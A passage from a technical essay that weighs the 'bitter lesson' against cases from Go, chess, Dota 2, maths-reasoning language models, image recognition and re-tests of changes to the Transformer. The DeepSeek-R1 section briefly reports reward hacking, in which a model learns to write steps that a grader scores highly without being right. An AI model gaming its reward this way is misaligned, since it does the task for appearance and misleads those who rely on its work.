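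This score overstates the harm done by human knowledge, because the network's design also changed. In DeepMind's ablations, replacing the older design with a residual network, which researchers at Microsoft had published in 2015, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead should score about 97 percent. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had AlphaGo Zero's design and learning method but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat it 89–11. DeepMind also trained the new network on human games alone, and this version predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did but played worse.

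Some knowledge of Go can still save computing power. David Wu, who developed the open-source program KataGo, trained it for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. It overtook Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method with about one-fiftieth of the computation. Some of Wu's changes would help a similar program in any game, while others gave the network facts about Go that AlphaGo Zero had to learn by itself. Wu worked at a far smaller scale than DeepMind, so it is unclear from his result whether the same changes would give a fiftyfold saving at DeepMind's scale.

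### Stockfish against Leela

DeepMind next applied the method to chess with a program called AlphaZero. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 against Stockfish, an open-source program that combined alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Volunteers then reimplemented AlphaZero's method in Leela Chess Zero, which runs a large network on GPUs. Leela beat Stockfish in two finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, 53.5–46.5 in 2019 and 52.5–47.5 in early 2020.

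In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network's inputs are a long list of yes-or-no facts, each combining the king's square with the type and square of another piece. One move changes only a few of these facts, so the program can update the first layer, which holds nearly all the parameters, by adding and subtracting a few rows of numbers. The remaining layers are tiny. An ordinary processor can therefore evaluate millions of positions a second, which let Stockfish keep its deep alpha-beta search.

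Stockfish had already won back the title in mid-2020 with its old evaluation function. With the new network it beat Leela in the next three finals, by 54.5–45.5, 53–47 and 56–44. Leela's larger network judges a single position better, but Stockfish gains more from searching many more positions in the same time. The results depend partly on the hardware, because Leela needs GPUs and Stockfish needs ordinary processors, and organisers can't make the two exactly equal.

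Stockfish shows that the largest network doesn't always win, but it is weaker evidence against Sutton than it looks. A learned network replaced its hand-written evaluation function, the last of which the developers deleted in 2023. Much of the network's training data comes from games that Leela played against itself. Volunteers also lend Stockfish a great deal of computing power to play thousands of test games for each proposed change. The network keeps a chess-specific inductive bias, that a move leaves most of the board unchanged, which makes it faster.

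### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base, and neither can see the whole map. A game lasts about 45 minutes. A program that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The benefit of many decisions comes only minutes later.

Reinforcement learning is the natural way to train such a program. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its parameters so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. When thousands of decisions separate an action from its result, it is hard to tell which action caused the result. Many researchers expected that long games would need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system sets goals, such as taking a tower, and another chooses the individual moves. OpenAI (2018) also expected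 this at the start of its Dota project.

OpenAI ended up using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm its researchers had published in 2017. PPO limits how far one update can move a program away from the behaviour that produced its training data. The Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, played 80 percent of its games against its current self and 20 percent against older versions, which kept it from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. Each of the five heroes had its own copy of the same network, an LSTM with about 159 million parameters.

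The first version of OpenAI Five to face professionals lost at Dota 2's main tournament in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 a later version beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then played the public for four days and won 7,215 of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it still won 99 percent of the rest. OpenAI attributes the later victories mainly to eight times as much training compute. By April 2019 the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7×10^22 operations, which would take four A100 GPUs about 20 months at peak speed.

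The program learned to plan much further ahead than its training procedure might suggest. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), the learning algorithm traced errors back through only 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds of play, at a time. But the program also learned to estimate future reward, and OpenAI weighted later rewards very heavily. In OpenAI's 2018 account, a reward lost half its weight if it was five minutes away, compared with half a second at most in the original PPO paper.

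OpenAI Five used a good deal of human knowledge. Berner and colleagues drew on their familiarity with the game to give it extra rewards for things good players care about, such as collecting gold. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. It played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes. In a simpler one-against-one version, an agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level than one with the extra rewards.

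OpenAI Five's win shows that beating the champions did not require a hierarchical method. It leaves open whether such a method would have needed less compute, because no one ran one with the same amount. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used about a fifth of the original compute and won over 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. Part of the original compute had been used while the game and the network design kept changing, so the team's accumulated engineering knowledge reduced the compute needed by at least a factor of five.

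More hardware also sped up learning, but less than proportionally. In one early-training comparison by Berner and colleagues, processing eight times as much data per update made learning about 2.5 times as fast, so the larger run used about three times as much compute to reach the same skill.

### Step graders and tree search for language models

Language models solve mathematics problems better when they write out their working first. But one wrong step usually makes everything after it wrong, and a model that produces a good solution may also produce bad ones. Researchers therefore tried to judge the steps as well as the answer.

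A process reward model is a second network that grades each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built one at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They paid people to mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. The grader learned to predict these marks, and a solution's score was the probability that every step was right. For example, a solution with four steps rated 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 scores about 0.17. The researchers then had a model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score.

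The method solved 78.2 percent of a set of competition problems from the MATH collection. It beat a grader that had learned only from final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It also won in a better-controlled comparison on models with about 200 times less pretraining compute, so the advantage held at both scales. But Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the model itself on the grader's scores.

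Tree search offered a way to use the same grades earlier, by treating each reasoning step as a move, exploring several continuations, and spending more effort on the promising ones. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) traces this work from Tree-of-Thoughts, which used simple search rules, to systems based on Monte Carlo tree search. The most impressive small system was rStar-Math, from Microsoft researchers. It repeatedly used tree search to produce solutions, checked their steps by running code, and trained both the model and the step grader on the results. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), its model, with only 7 billion parameters, reached 90.0 percent on MATH and 53.3 percent on AIME, a hard American school competition with whole-number answers.

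### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both ideas at a much larger scale and dropped them, for reasons given in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to decide automatically whether an unfinished argument was correct so far. People could grade the steps, but not at the necessary scale. A model trained against a grader also learns to write steps that earn high scores without being right, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the grader to counter this takes more computing power. The team judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

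For tree search, the team had the model divide its answers into tagged steps, searched for good solutions using a second network that estimated their chances of success, trained both networks on the results, and repeated the process. This is close to AlphaGo Zero's procedure. It failed because text offers vastly more continuations than a board game does, and limiting the number at each step left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network, on which everything else depended, was also difficult to train for partly finished text. The paper adds that these failures don't prove that either idea is unworkable, and that tree search can help a finished model answer questions.

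The successful method was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution earned one reward for the right final answer and another for using the required format. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO is a simplified relative of PPO that needs no separate network to estimate future reward. During training, without being told how to reason, the model began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches.

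R1-Zero, the first model trained this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024 over the run. DeepSeek then trained R1, which also learned from selected examples to make its reasoning readable and improve its general usefulness. The table compares both with DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model but was then trained conventionally.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
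|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The gain was largest where a program could check the answers. R1-Zero's rewards hardly covered following instructions, and it was much worse at this than V3. The extra examples and rewards used to train R1 restored most of that ability. AIME 2024 problems might have appeared in the pretraining text, but R1 also solved 75 percent of AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

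DeepSeek first tried plain reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. A university group limited to the smaller models could reasonably have concluded that the method needed graders and search to work.

Model size was only part of the explanation. In a later experiment in *DeepSeek-R1*, the same kind of training lifted a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics to 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 percent for the version with conventional training. rStar-Math scored far higher at the same size, with 53.3 percent. The two systems started from different models and rStar-Math also searched while answering, so the gap is only suggestive. If it holds up, graders and search have a large advantage at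 small scale that plain reinforcement learning removes at large scale. Nobody has published an experiment that runs both methods at several model sizes under equal budgets, which would settle the question.

Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero was fairly cheap, at about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. Pretraining the underlying model was the expensive part. The model had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation, or more than 80 years of work for four A100s. The pretraining text also contained a lot of worked mathematics and, by accident, some answers written by OpenAI's models, so plain reinforcement learning had good material to select from.

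### From checkable answers to proofs

R1's method needs answers that a program can check, but a proof has no single final number to compare. One solution is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts only valid steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with reinforcement learning and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's, and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proof removes two of DeepSeek's difficulties, because the language defines what a step is and the checker verifies whether it is right.

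A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the contest's time limit, working in ordinary language. Grader models also came back into use. DeepSeek's own DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) learned to write proofs using rewards from a second model that graded each proof as a whole, so there was no need to define what counts as a step.

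The strongest mathematics systems of 2026 use both general reasoning and formal proof. A general model typically finds the argument in ordinary language, and a proof checker then verifies a formal version of it. The companies have published little about how much explicit tree search these systems use, so it is unclear whether the method that failed at DeepSeek has since succeeded elsewhere.

Academic work on tree search and step grading has continued. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during reinforcement learning rather than when answering, and chooses which partial solution to extend from the whole tree instead of always starting again at the top. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) still recommends step graders for mathematics, arguing that one logical error invalidates everything that follows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) agrees with DeepSeek that, where answers can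 be checked, only outcomes should be rewarded. It argues that rewarding each step would have kept R1 from learning to correct itself, a claim DeepSeek's published experiments don't test. The guide also says outcome rewards alone may be insufficient for subjective tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result.

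## Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers in image recognition

Sutton's last example, in 2019, was computer vision, where he wrote that researchers had given up their hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes and that modern networks kept only convolution and a few similar assumptions. A year later, a team at Google removed convolution too with the Vision Transformer. Their result became a standard example of an assumption that helps when data are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful, though a stronger convolutional network has since matched the Vision Transformer.

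### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Each team received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and its program could make five guesses at the category of each test image. In 2012 most teams trained a fairly simple classifier on features that people had designed, such as SIFT, which summarises a small patch of an image by the directions of the edges in it.

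*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the neural network now known as AlexNet, which learned its features from raw pixels. The three researchers, at the University of Toronto, entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition. According to the official results, it had an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that combined several kinds of hand-designed features. A second Toronto entry, also trained on extra ImageNet images, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, so the extra data account for only about a tenth of the final lead.

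AlexNet could make better use of the 1.2 million images that every team had. Earlier collections had typically held tens of thousands of labelled images, far too few for a network with 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the total at about 4.7×10^17 operations, which four A100s at peak speed could perform in about six minutes. The Toronto group expected its results to improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that general learning procedures, the approach they had won with as academics, scale better than methods built on expert engineering. Sutton's essay made essentially the same argument two years later.

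Other groups quickly adopted convolutional networks. An Oxford group had an error rate of 27.0 percent with hand-designed features in 2012. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists the group at 15.2 percent with a combination of its older approach and a convolutional network.

### What convolution assumes

AlexNet still contained human knowledge in the form of convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the results, so one filter might respond strongly to vertical edges and another to patches of green.

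A convolutional layer builds in two inductive biases. The first is locality, the assumption that nearby pixels are related, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. The second is the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so the layer uses the same weights at every position. If a cat moves to the right, the layer's responses move to the right with it.

Local connections and weight sharing together greatly reduce the number of parameters. A layer that connected every pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale image to every point of an equally large output would need about 2.5 billion weights, whereas a 3-by-3 filter needs nine. No convolutional layer in AlexNet held more than 1 percent of the parameters, yet removing any one of them made the network worse. Convolution accounts only for shifts in position. AlexNet had to be trained on mirrored copies of images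 to learn that a mirrored dog is still a dog, and other symmetries, such as rotation, also need extra examples or a special design.

Krizhevsky and colleagues justified the assumptions built into convolutional networks as a substitute for the data they didn't have. They called these assumptions "strong and mostly correct", and expected that a network without them would be harder to train but could, in theory, perform slightly better.

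### The Vision Transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested the Vision Transformer (ViT) at Google. ViT cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224-by-224 image. It converts each patch into a list of numbers and processes these lists as a Transformer processes tokens of text. In every layer, an operation called attention compares each patch with every patch in the image, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the information from all the patches. Even the first layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the image.

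The Vision Transformer's design doesn't specify which patches are neighbours. Instead, the network learns a list of numbers for each position and adds it to the patch there. After training, nearby positions had similar lists, and the lists reflected the image's rows and columns. Supplying the two-dimensional layout by hand didn't help (64.0 percent accuracy on a quick test, against 64.2 without it), but leaving out positions altogether lowered accuracy by almost three points. The design still makes a few assumptions about images, mainly by cutting them into patches and applying the same small network to each one.

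Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs of several sizes on three image collections, the largest of which, JFT-300M, is private to Google. They then fine-tuned and tested each model on ImageNet. They compared the ViTs with enlarged ResNets, a type of convolutional network (ConvNet), which Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues had pretrained on the same three collections for *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019). The table gives the accuracy of the best ViT and of the largest ResNet.

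| Pretraining collection | Images | Best ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91% | 81.30% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 85.15% | 85.39% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 88.04% | 87.54% |

The ResNet clearly outperformed the ViT on the smallest collection, the two were about level at 14 million images, and the ViT did better on the largest. The comparison slightly favours the ResNet, which was tested on images at a higher resolution. At a similar resolution and with one further refinement, the ViT's best score on the largest collection rose to 88.55 percent. Five of the researchers had helped to build the ResNet baseline, so they had little reason to neglect it.

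"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compares Vision Transformers (ViTs) with ResNets, a type of convolutional network. Both were trained with the same settings on random samples of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M, and on the whole collection. A small ViT that ran slightly faster than a standard ResNet did much worse than the ResNet when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. The same was true of a larger ViT and a larger ResNet.

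### Why the curves cross

When there are few training images, many parameter settings fit them, but most of those settings would fail on new images. Convolution rules out a large share of the bad settings before training begins. A ConvNet that has learned to recognise an ear in the top left of an image can also recognise it in the bottom right, but a ViT may need examples in both places.

Convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image and that nearby pixels matter most to its meaning. This assumption helps much less when a model trains on hundreds of millions of images, because they already show similar patterns in different places. It can also become a limitation, because it is only mostly correct. Sky tends to be at the top of a photograph, and the meaning of a patch may depend on something across the frame, which a ConvNet can take into account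 only after many layers. Convolutional networks therefore start with a lower error than Vision Transformers but reduce it more slowly as data grows, so the two error curves can cross.

An experiment cited by Erdil and Besiroglu fits this account. Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature ViT the same compute as a ConvNet from 1989, and the ViT performed badly.

The amount of data seems to matter more here than the amount of compute. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained all their models on the 303 million images, ViTs beat ResNets at every level of compute they tried, and needed only a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five tests. The ImageNet results alone suggest that this advantage stayed fairly steady as compute grew. The smallest ViT matched a ResNet that had used 1.7 times as much compute. A ViT trained with about 28 times as much compute as the smallest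 one nearly matched a ResNet that had used 2.1 times as much as that larger ViT.

The gain from adding convolution to a ViT shrank as compute increased. One hybrid, which processed the image with a ResNet before the Transformer, scored 84.9 percent after about 1.1×10^20 operations, while a pure ViT scored 84.2 percent after twice as many. At about 1.6×10^21 operations, the hybrid and the pure ViT both scored 87.1 percent.

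Academics can now get the compute behind these results. Training the largest ViT took 4.3×10^21 operations, about 9,000 times AlexNet's total. Four A100s at peak speed would need about 40 days for that. The JFT-300M dataset was harder to get, and a university group that could train only on ImageNet in 2020 would have found that the ViT did worse than convolutional networks.

### Better recipes and a stronger ConvNet

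Part of the ViT's weakness on small data came from its training recipe. Soon after the Google paper, Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT, a ViT, on ImageNet alone with a better recipe. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists its accuracy as 83.1 percent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reached 77.9 percent with a network of the same size and the same 1.3 million images, so about five points of the shortfall came from the recipe rather than from the convolutional assumptions that a ViT lacks.

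ConvNets also improved. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), even ResNets reach similar accuracy to ViTs when trained with modern procedures. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices previously tried separately into ConvNeXt, a pure ConvNet that competed with a popular family of ViTs. In *CoAtNet*'s comparison of models pretrained on JFT-300M, a pure ConvNet called NFNet-F4+ reached 89.2 percent accuracy, higher than the best ViT in the 2020 paper and with less training time. *CoAtNet*'s own hybrids of convolution and attention did better still. The largest, pretrained on about 3 billion images, reached 90.88 percent, compared with 90.45 for the best pure ViT of the time. These results suggest that convolution still improved accuracy at a scale where the 2020 hybrids had lost their lead.

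Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind then challenged the 2020 result most directly in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They argued that many ViT papers had compared against weak ConvNets, typically the original ResNet, and that the strongest ViTs had used far more compute than any ConvNet. They pretrained the unmodified 2021 NFNet design on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labelled images, after tuning a few settings such as the learning rate. Their compute budgets ranged from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips, Google's own processors for neural networks. The largest is roughly 5×10^22 operations at peak speed. Error on unseen images fell with compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, as it does for language models.

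The table compares their largest ConvNet with ViTs from earlier Google papers, after each model had been adjusted on ImageNet.

| Model | Type | TPU-v4 core-hours for pretraining | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | ConvNet | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | ViT | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | ViT | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | ViT | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A further refinement in the last stage of training raised the ConvNet's accuracy to 90.4 percent. The best result Smith and colleagues knew of for an NFNet trained without extra data was 86.8 percent, so the ConvNet gained a great deal from scale.

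The match is close but not exact, because the ViTs trained on JFT-3B, a somewhat smaller collection, and the recipes for the final stage were different. Smith and colleagues estimated the ViTs' hours from their speed on TPU-v4 chips, for which NFNets were optimised. On the older TPU-v3, the ConvNet would have needed slightly more time than the two smaller ViTs. ImageNet accuracy also separates models poorly near 90 percent, where the largest ViT used more than twice the compute of the others and gained only 0.15 to 0.25 points.

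Even so, the finding changes how the 2020 result should be read. The ViT's twofold to fourfold gain was over ResNets, and it mostly disappears against a better ConvNet. ResNets falling behind at 300 million images is therefore weak evidence that convolution itself becomes a handicap. Dosovitskiy and colleagues could hardly have known this, because NFNets appeared at about the same time as the first ViT papers. Smith and colleagues concluded that their work supports the bitter lesson, because compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model. In their view, scale makes the choice between the two designs unimportant, whereas Dosovitskiy and colleagues had written that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

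### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Meta's flagship image model, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), is a ViT with 7 billion parameters. It learned without labels from images posted on Instagram, about 1.7 billion of them according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). Meta then trained smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts to imitate it, for users with less hardware. Meta didn't train a ConvNet of similar size from scratch, so its choice doesn't show that a ViT was necessary. A company may also prefer ViTs because it can use similar components for images and text, as Smith and colleagues note.

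*DINOv3* also reports that, with the previous version of Meta's training method, the model's descriptions of individual image patches got worse during long runs, but only in networks with more than about 300 million parameters. The team fixed this with an additional training objective, which a group working with smaller networks would have had no reason to look for.

Most comparisons with equal data and similar compute are much smaller in scale. *ViT-5* (2026) trains a ViT on ImageNet alone and reports 86.0 percent accuracy, against 85.5 for the best ConvNet of similar size and compute, so a ViT can now outperform ConvNets even where they used to have their clearest lead. A larger NFNet cited by Smith and colleagues still scores higher, at 86.8 percent. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared a ConvNet with 95 million parameters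 and a ViT with 97 million in the same system for detecting objects in aerial photographs. The ConvNet scored 11 points higher on the usual measure of accuracy, although the ViT trained about 15 percent faster.

Radiology provides the best-controlled recent test. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) compared ConvNets and ViTs on the same 630,000 three-dimensional scans, with a limit of 400 GPU-hours for each pretraining run. Separate teams each had about 25,000 GPU-hours to tune one training method for both designs, which makes an under-tuned baseline unlikely. ConvNets were better at outlining organs and tumours and at locating lesions, while ViTs were better at classifying whole scans.

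The researchers then moved to 2.1 million scans and tried larger networks. Enlarging the ViT from 205 to 674 million parameters helped substantially, while enlarging the ConvNet from 102 to 696 million helped only with locating lesions. They therefore kept the small ConvNet, which took about 500 GPU-hours to pretrain, and the large ViT, which took 12,500. As before, the ConvNet was better at outlining and the ViT at classification. The ConvNet's lead is more convincing because it used a twenty-fifth of the compute. The ViT's lead may be partly due to its extra compute, and its average score was practically the same as an older ConvNet's, which was pretrained on 148,000 scans.

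This suggests that convolution's assumption of locality stays useful longer for tasks that require locating things precisely. Harsy and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether the ConvNet's lead would eventually shrink, which would have required new pretraining runs at several data and model sizes. Their evaluation alone had already used more than 50,000 GPU-hours.

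## Published changes to the Transformer, re-tested in 2021 and 2026

Most papers on network design change one part of the Transformer, rather than propose a whole new network, and report that the changed version beats the standard one. Teams at Google in 2021 and at the Chinese company Tencent in 2026 re-tested dozens of these changes in shared software and found that most of the gains disappeared. Both teams used small models, so growth in scale can't be the main reason.

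### The parts of a layer

A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two blocks. In the attention block, each token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, much as patches do in a Vision Transformer. The block scores how relevant each earlier token is, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so a score well above the others gets nearly all the weight. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

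The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and shrinks the list again. Normalization rescales the numbers to keep them in a similar range from layer to layer. The residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a block that computes f(h) from h passes h + f(h) to the next block. Researchers have proposed changes to all three of these parts and to attention.

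### Google's re-test

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-implemented more than 40 changes to the Transformer in one Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* The baseline had 223 million parameters and was pretrained on about 34 billion tokens. Every variant used the same data and hyperparameters, though two needed a different optimizer, and the researchers matched the baseline's parameter count or number of operations where they could. They tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

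The main results cover 51 variants. By the end of pretraining, 15 had a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, but only eight were lower by more than 0.02. Five of those eight put a gate in the feed-forward block, so the block multiplies two versions of the expanded list and one controls how much of the other gets through. The best of these, SwiGLU, had a loss of 1.789 and raised the score on SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks, from 71.7 to 76.0 with no extra operations. The other three added a large pool of parameters, of which each token uses only a small part. Two of them were mixture-of-experts networks, which keep many alternative feed-forward blocks and send each token to one or a few. The larger one had 1.1 billion parameters, used 5 percent more operations than the baseline, and had the lowest loss of all, 1.758.

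SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts remained in use. Tencent's team used SwiGLU in its baseline five years later, and the large open-weight models discussed below are all mixtures of experts.

Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful changes were simple, added parameters or running time, or came from the codebase they were using. The success of changes from that codebase suggests that a gain can depend on details of the software, or that the inventors had already adjusted the software to suit their idea. Programming mistakes are a less likely explanation for the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied approved it.

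Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The team tried to improve one change that had failed, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After the first eighth of pretraining, its loss was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. The team tried 25 other configurations, but only two did better, and the best had a loss of 2.265. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without delicate tuning. This rule is sensible for an engineer choosing what to adopt, but a change that fails under it may still work with its own settings.

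### Re-tests with equal tuning

Other re-tests tune every method equally hard, and gains have vanished in these too. In 2020 Musgrave, Belongie and Lim published *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, such as photographs of the same bird species. Recent papers had reported more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. But the newer methods often used larger networks, and many researchers had chosen when to stop training by looking at accuracy on the test images. Musgrave and colleagues gave old and new methods the same network and the same automatic search for good settings, and found that the newer methods were hardly more accurate.

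The 2023 paper *No Train No Gain*, by Jean Kaddour and colleagues, similarly re-tested methods meant to make language-model training more efficient. These methods skip or copy layers, select the most useful examples, or use one of two new optimizers. Training normally ends with the learning rate falling almost to zero, which lowers the loss considerably. If researchers plan a long baseline run and measure its loss halfway through, the learning rate is still high and the baseline looks worse than it should. Kaddour and colleagues set the baseline's learning rate to finish falling exactly when the training budget ran out, and the savings from the new methods vanished.

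In both cases the advantage came from an unfair comparison, and a company would have found no gain at any scale.

### Tencent's re-test

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated Google's exercise with newer changes. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unchanged baseline. The other 19 are ten changes to attention, three to the feed-forward block, two to normalization and four to the residual connection. The baseline had 1.2 billion parameters. Each model trained on 23 billion tokens, which took about 1.7×10^20 operations and about 16 hours on eight chips. The data, their order and all general hyperparameters were the same for every model.

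Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their average score on 12 tests, such as school science questions and reading comprehension, instead of by loss. They also measured how much this average varies by chance. Three training runs of the baseline with different random seeds scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, which gives a mean of 0.4829 and a standard deviation of 0.00208. A z-score expresses a method's lead over the baseline as a multiple of that standard deviation. The best method, Softpick, subtracts a small constant from every softmax weight and sets negative results to zero. It scored 0.4922, so

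z = (0.4922 − 0.4829) / 0.00208 = 4.47

| Change | Part of the layer | Score at 1.2 billion parameters | z | Lead over the baseline at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Attention | 0.4922 | +4.47 | +0.0095 |
| HybridNorm | Normalization | 0.4896 | +3.19 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Attention | 0.4882 | +2.51 | +0.0139 |
| Baseline | | 0.4829 | 0 | 0 |
| DenseFormer | Residual connection | 0.4809 | −0.97 | Not run |
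| Hyper-connections | Residual connection | 0.4626 | −9.79 | Training failed |
| Attention residuals | Residual connection | 0.4218 | −29.47 | −0.0667 |
| Sigmoid attention | Attention | 0.3217 | −77.68 | −0.1803 |

Of the 19 changes, six had z-scores above 2, six had z-scores below −2, and seven fell in between. Even if none of the changes had any effect, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about 62 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5 percent by 19, which raises the threshold to a z-score of about 3, and only Softpick and HybridNorm passed.

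Even this is generous, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Softpick also has three runs, and a test that allows for the small number of runs gives a probability of 0.0053 that luck alone would produce a lead this large. Multiplied by 19, that becomes 0.10, which would not pass.

The team then trained 13 configurations at 3 billion parameters. All three runs of HybridNorm, which normalizes before the attention block but after the feed-forward block, collapsed within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of normalizing after a block, which lets the model's internal values vary more and more as layers are added. The larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one.

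The other results at 3 billion parameters are better than the paper's title suggests. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size finished training, and all seven beat it again. Their average lead grew from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, and none of the leads shrank. However, the team trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven changes look better than they are. The ranking of the seven also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth and a combination of QK-Norm with a gated feed-forward block rising from sixth to first.

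### Why sigmoid attention looked fine on loss

Sigmoid attention shows why the team preferred test scores to loss as a measure of performance. The loss with sigmoid attention was 2.547, only slightly above the baseline's 2.489, but the average test score was 16 percentage points lower.

The method drops softmax. Tencent's version instead converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, then divides it by the number of tokens in the text. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.33, 0.24 and 0.24, so the best match no longer dominates. In a text of 1,024 tokens, no token can have a weight above 1/1,024. The model therefore has trouble picking out one earlier word and copying it.

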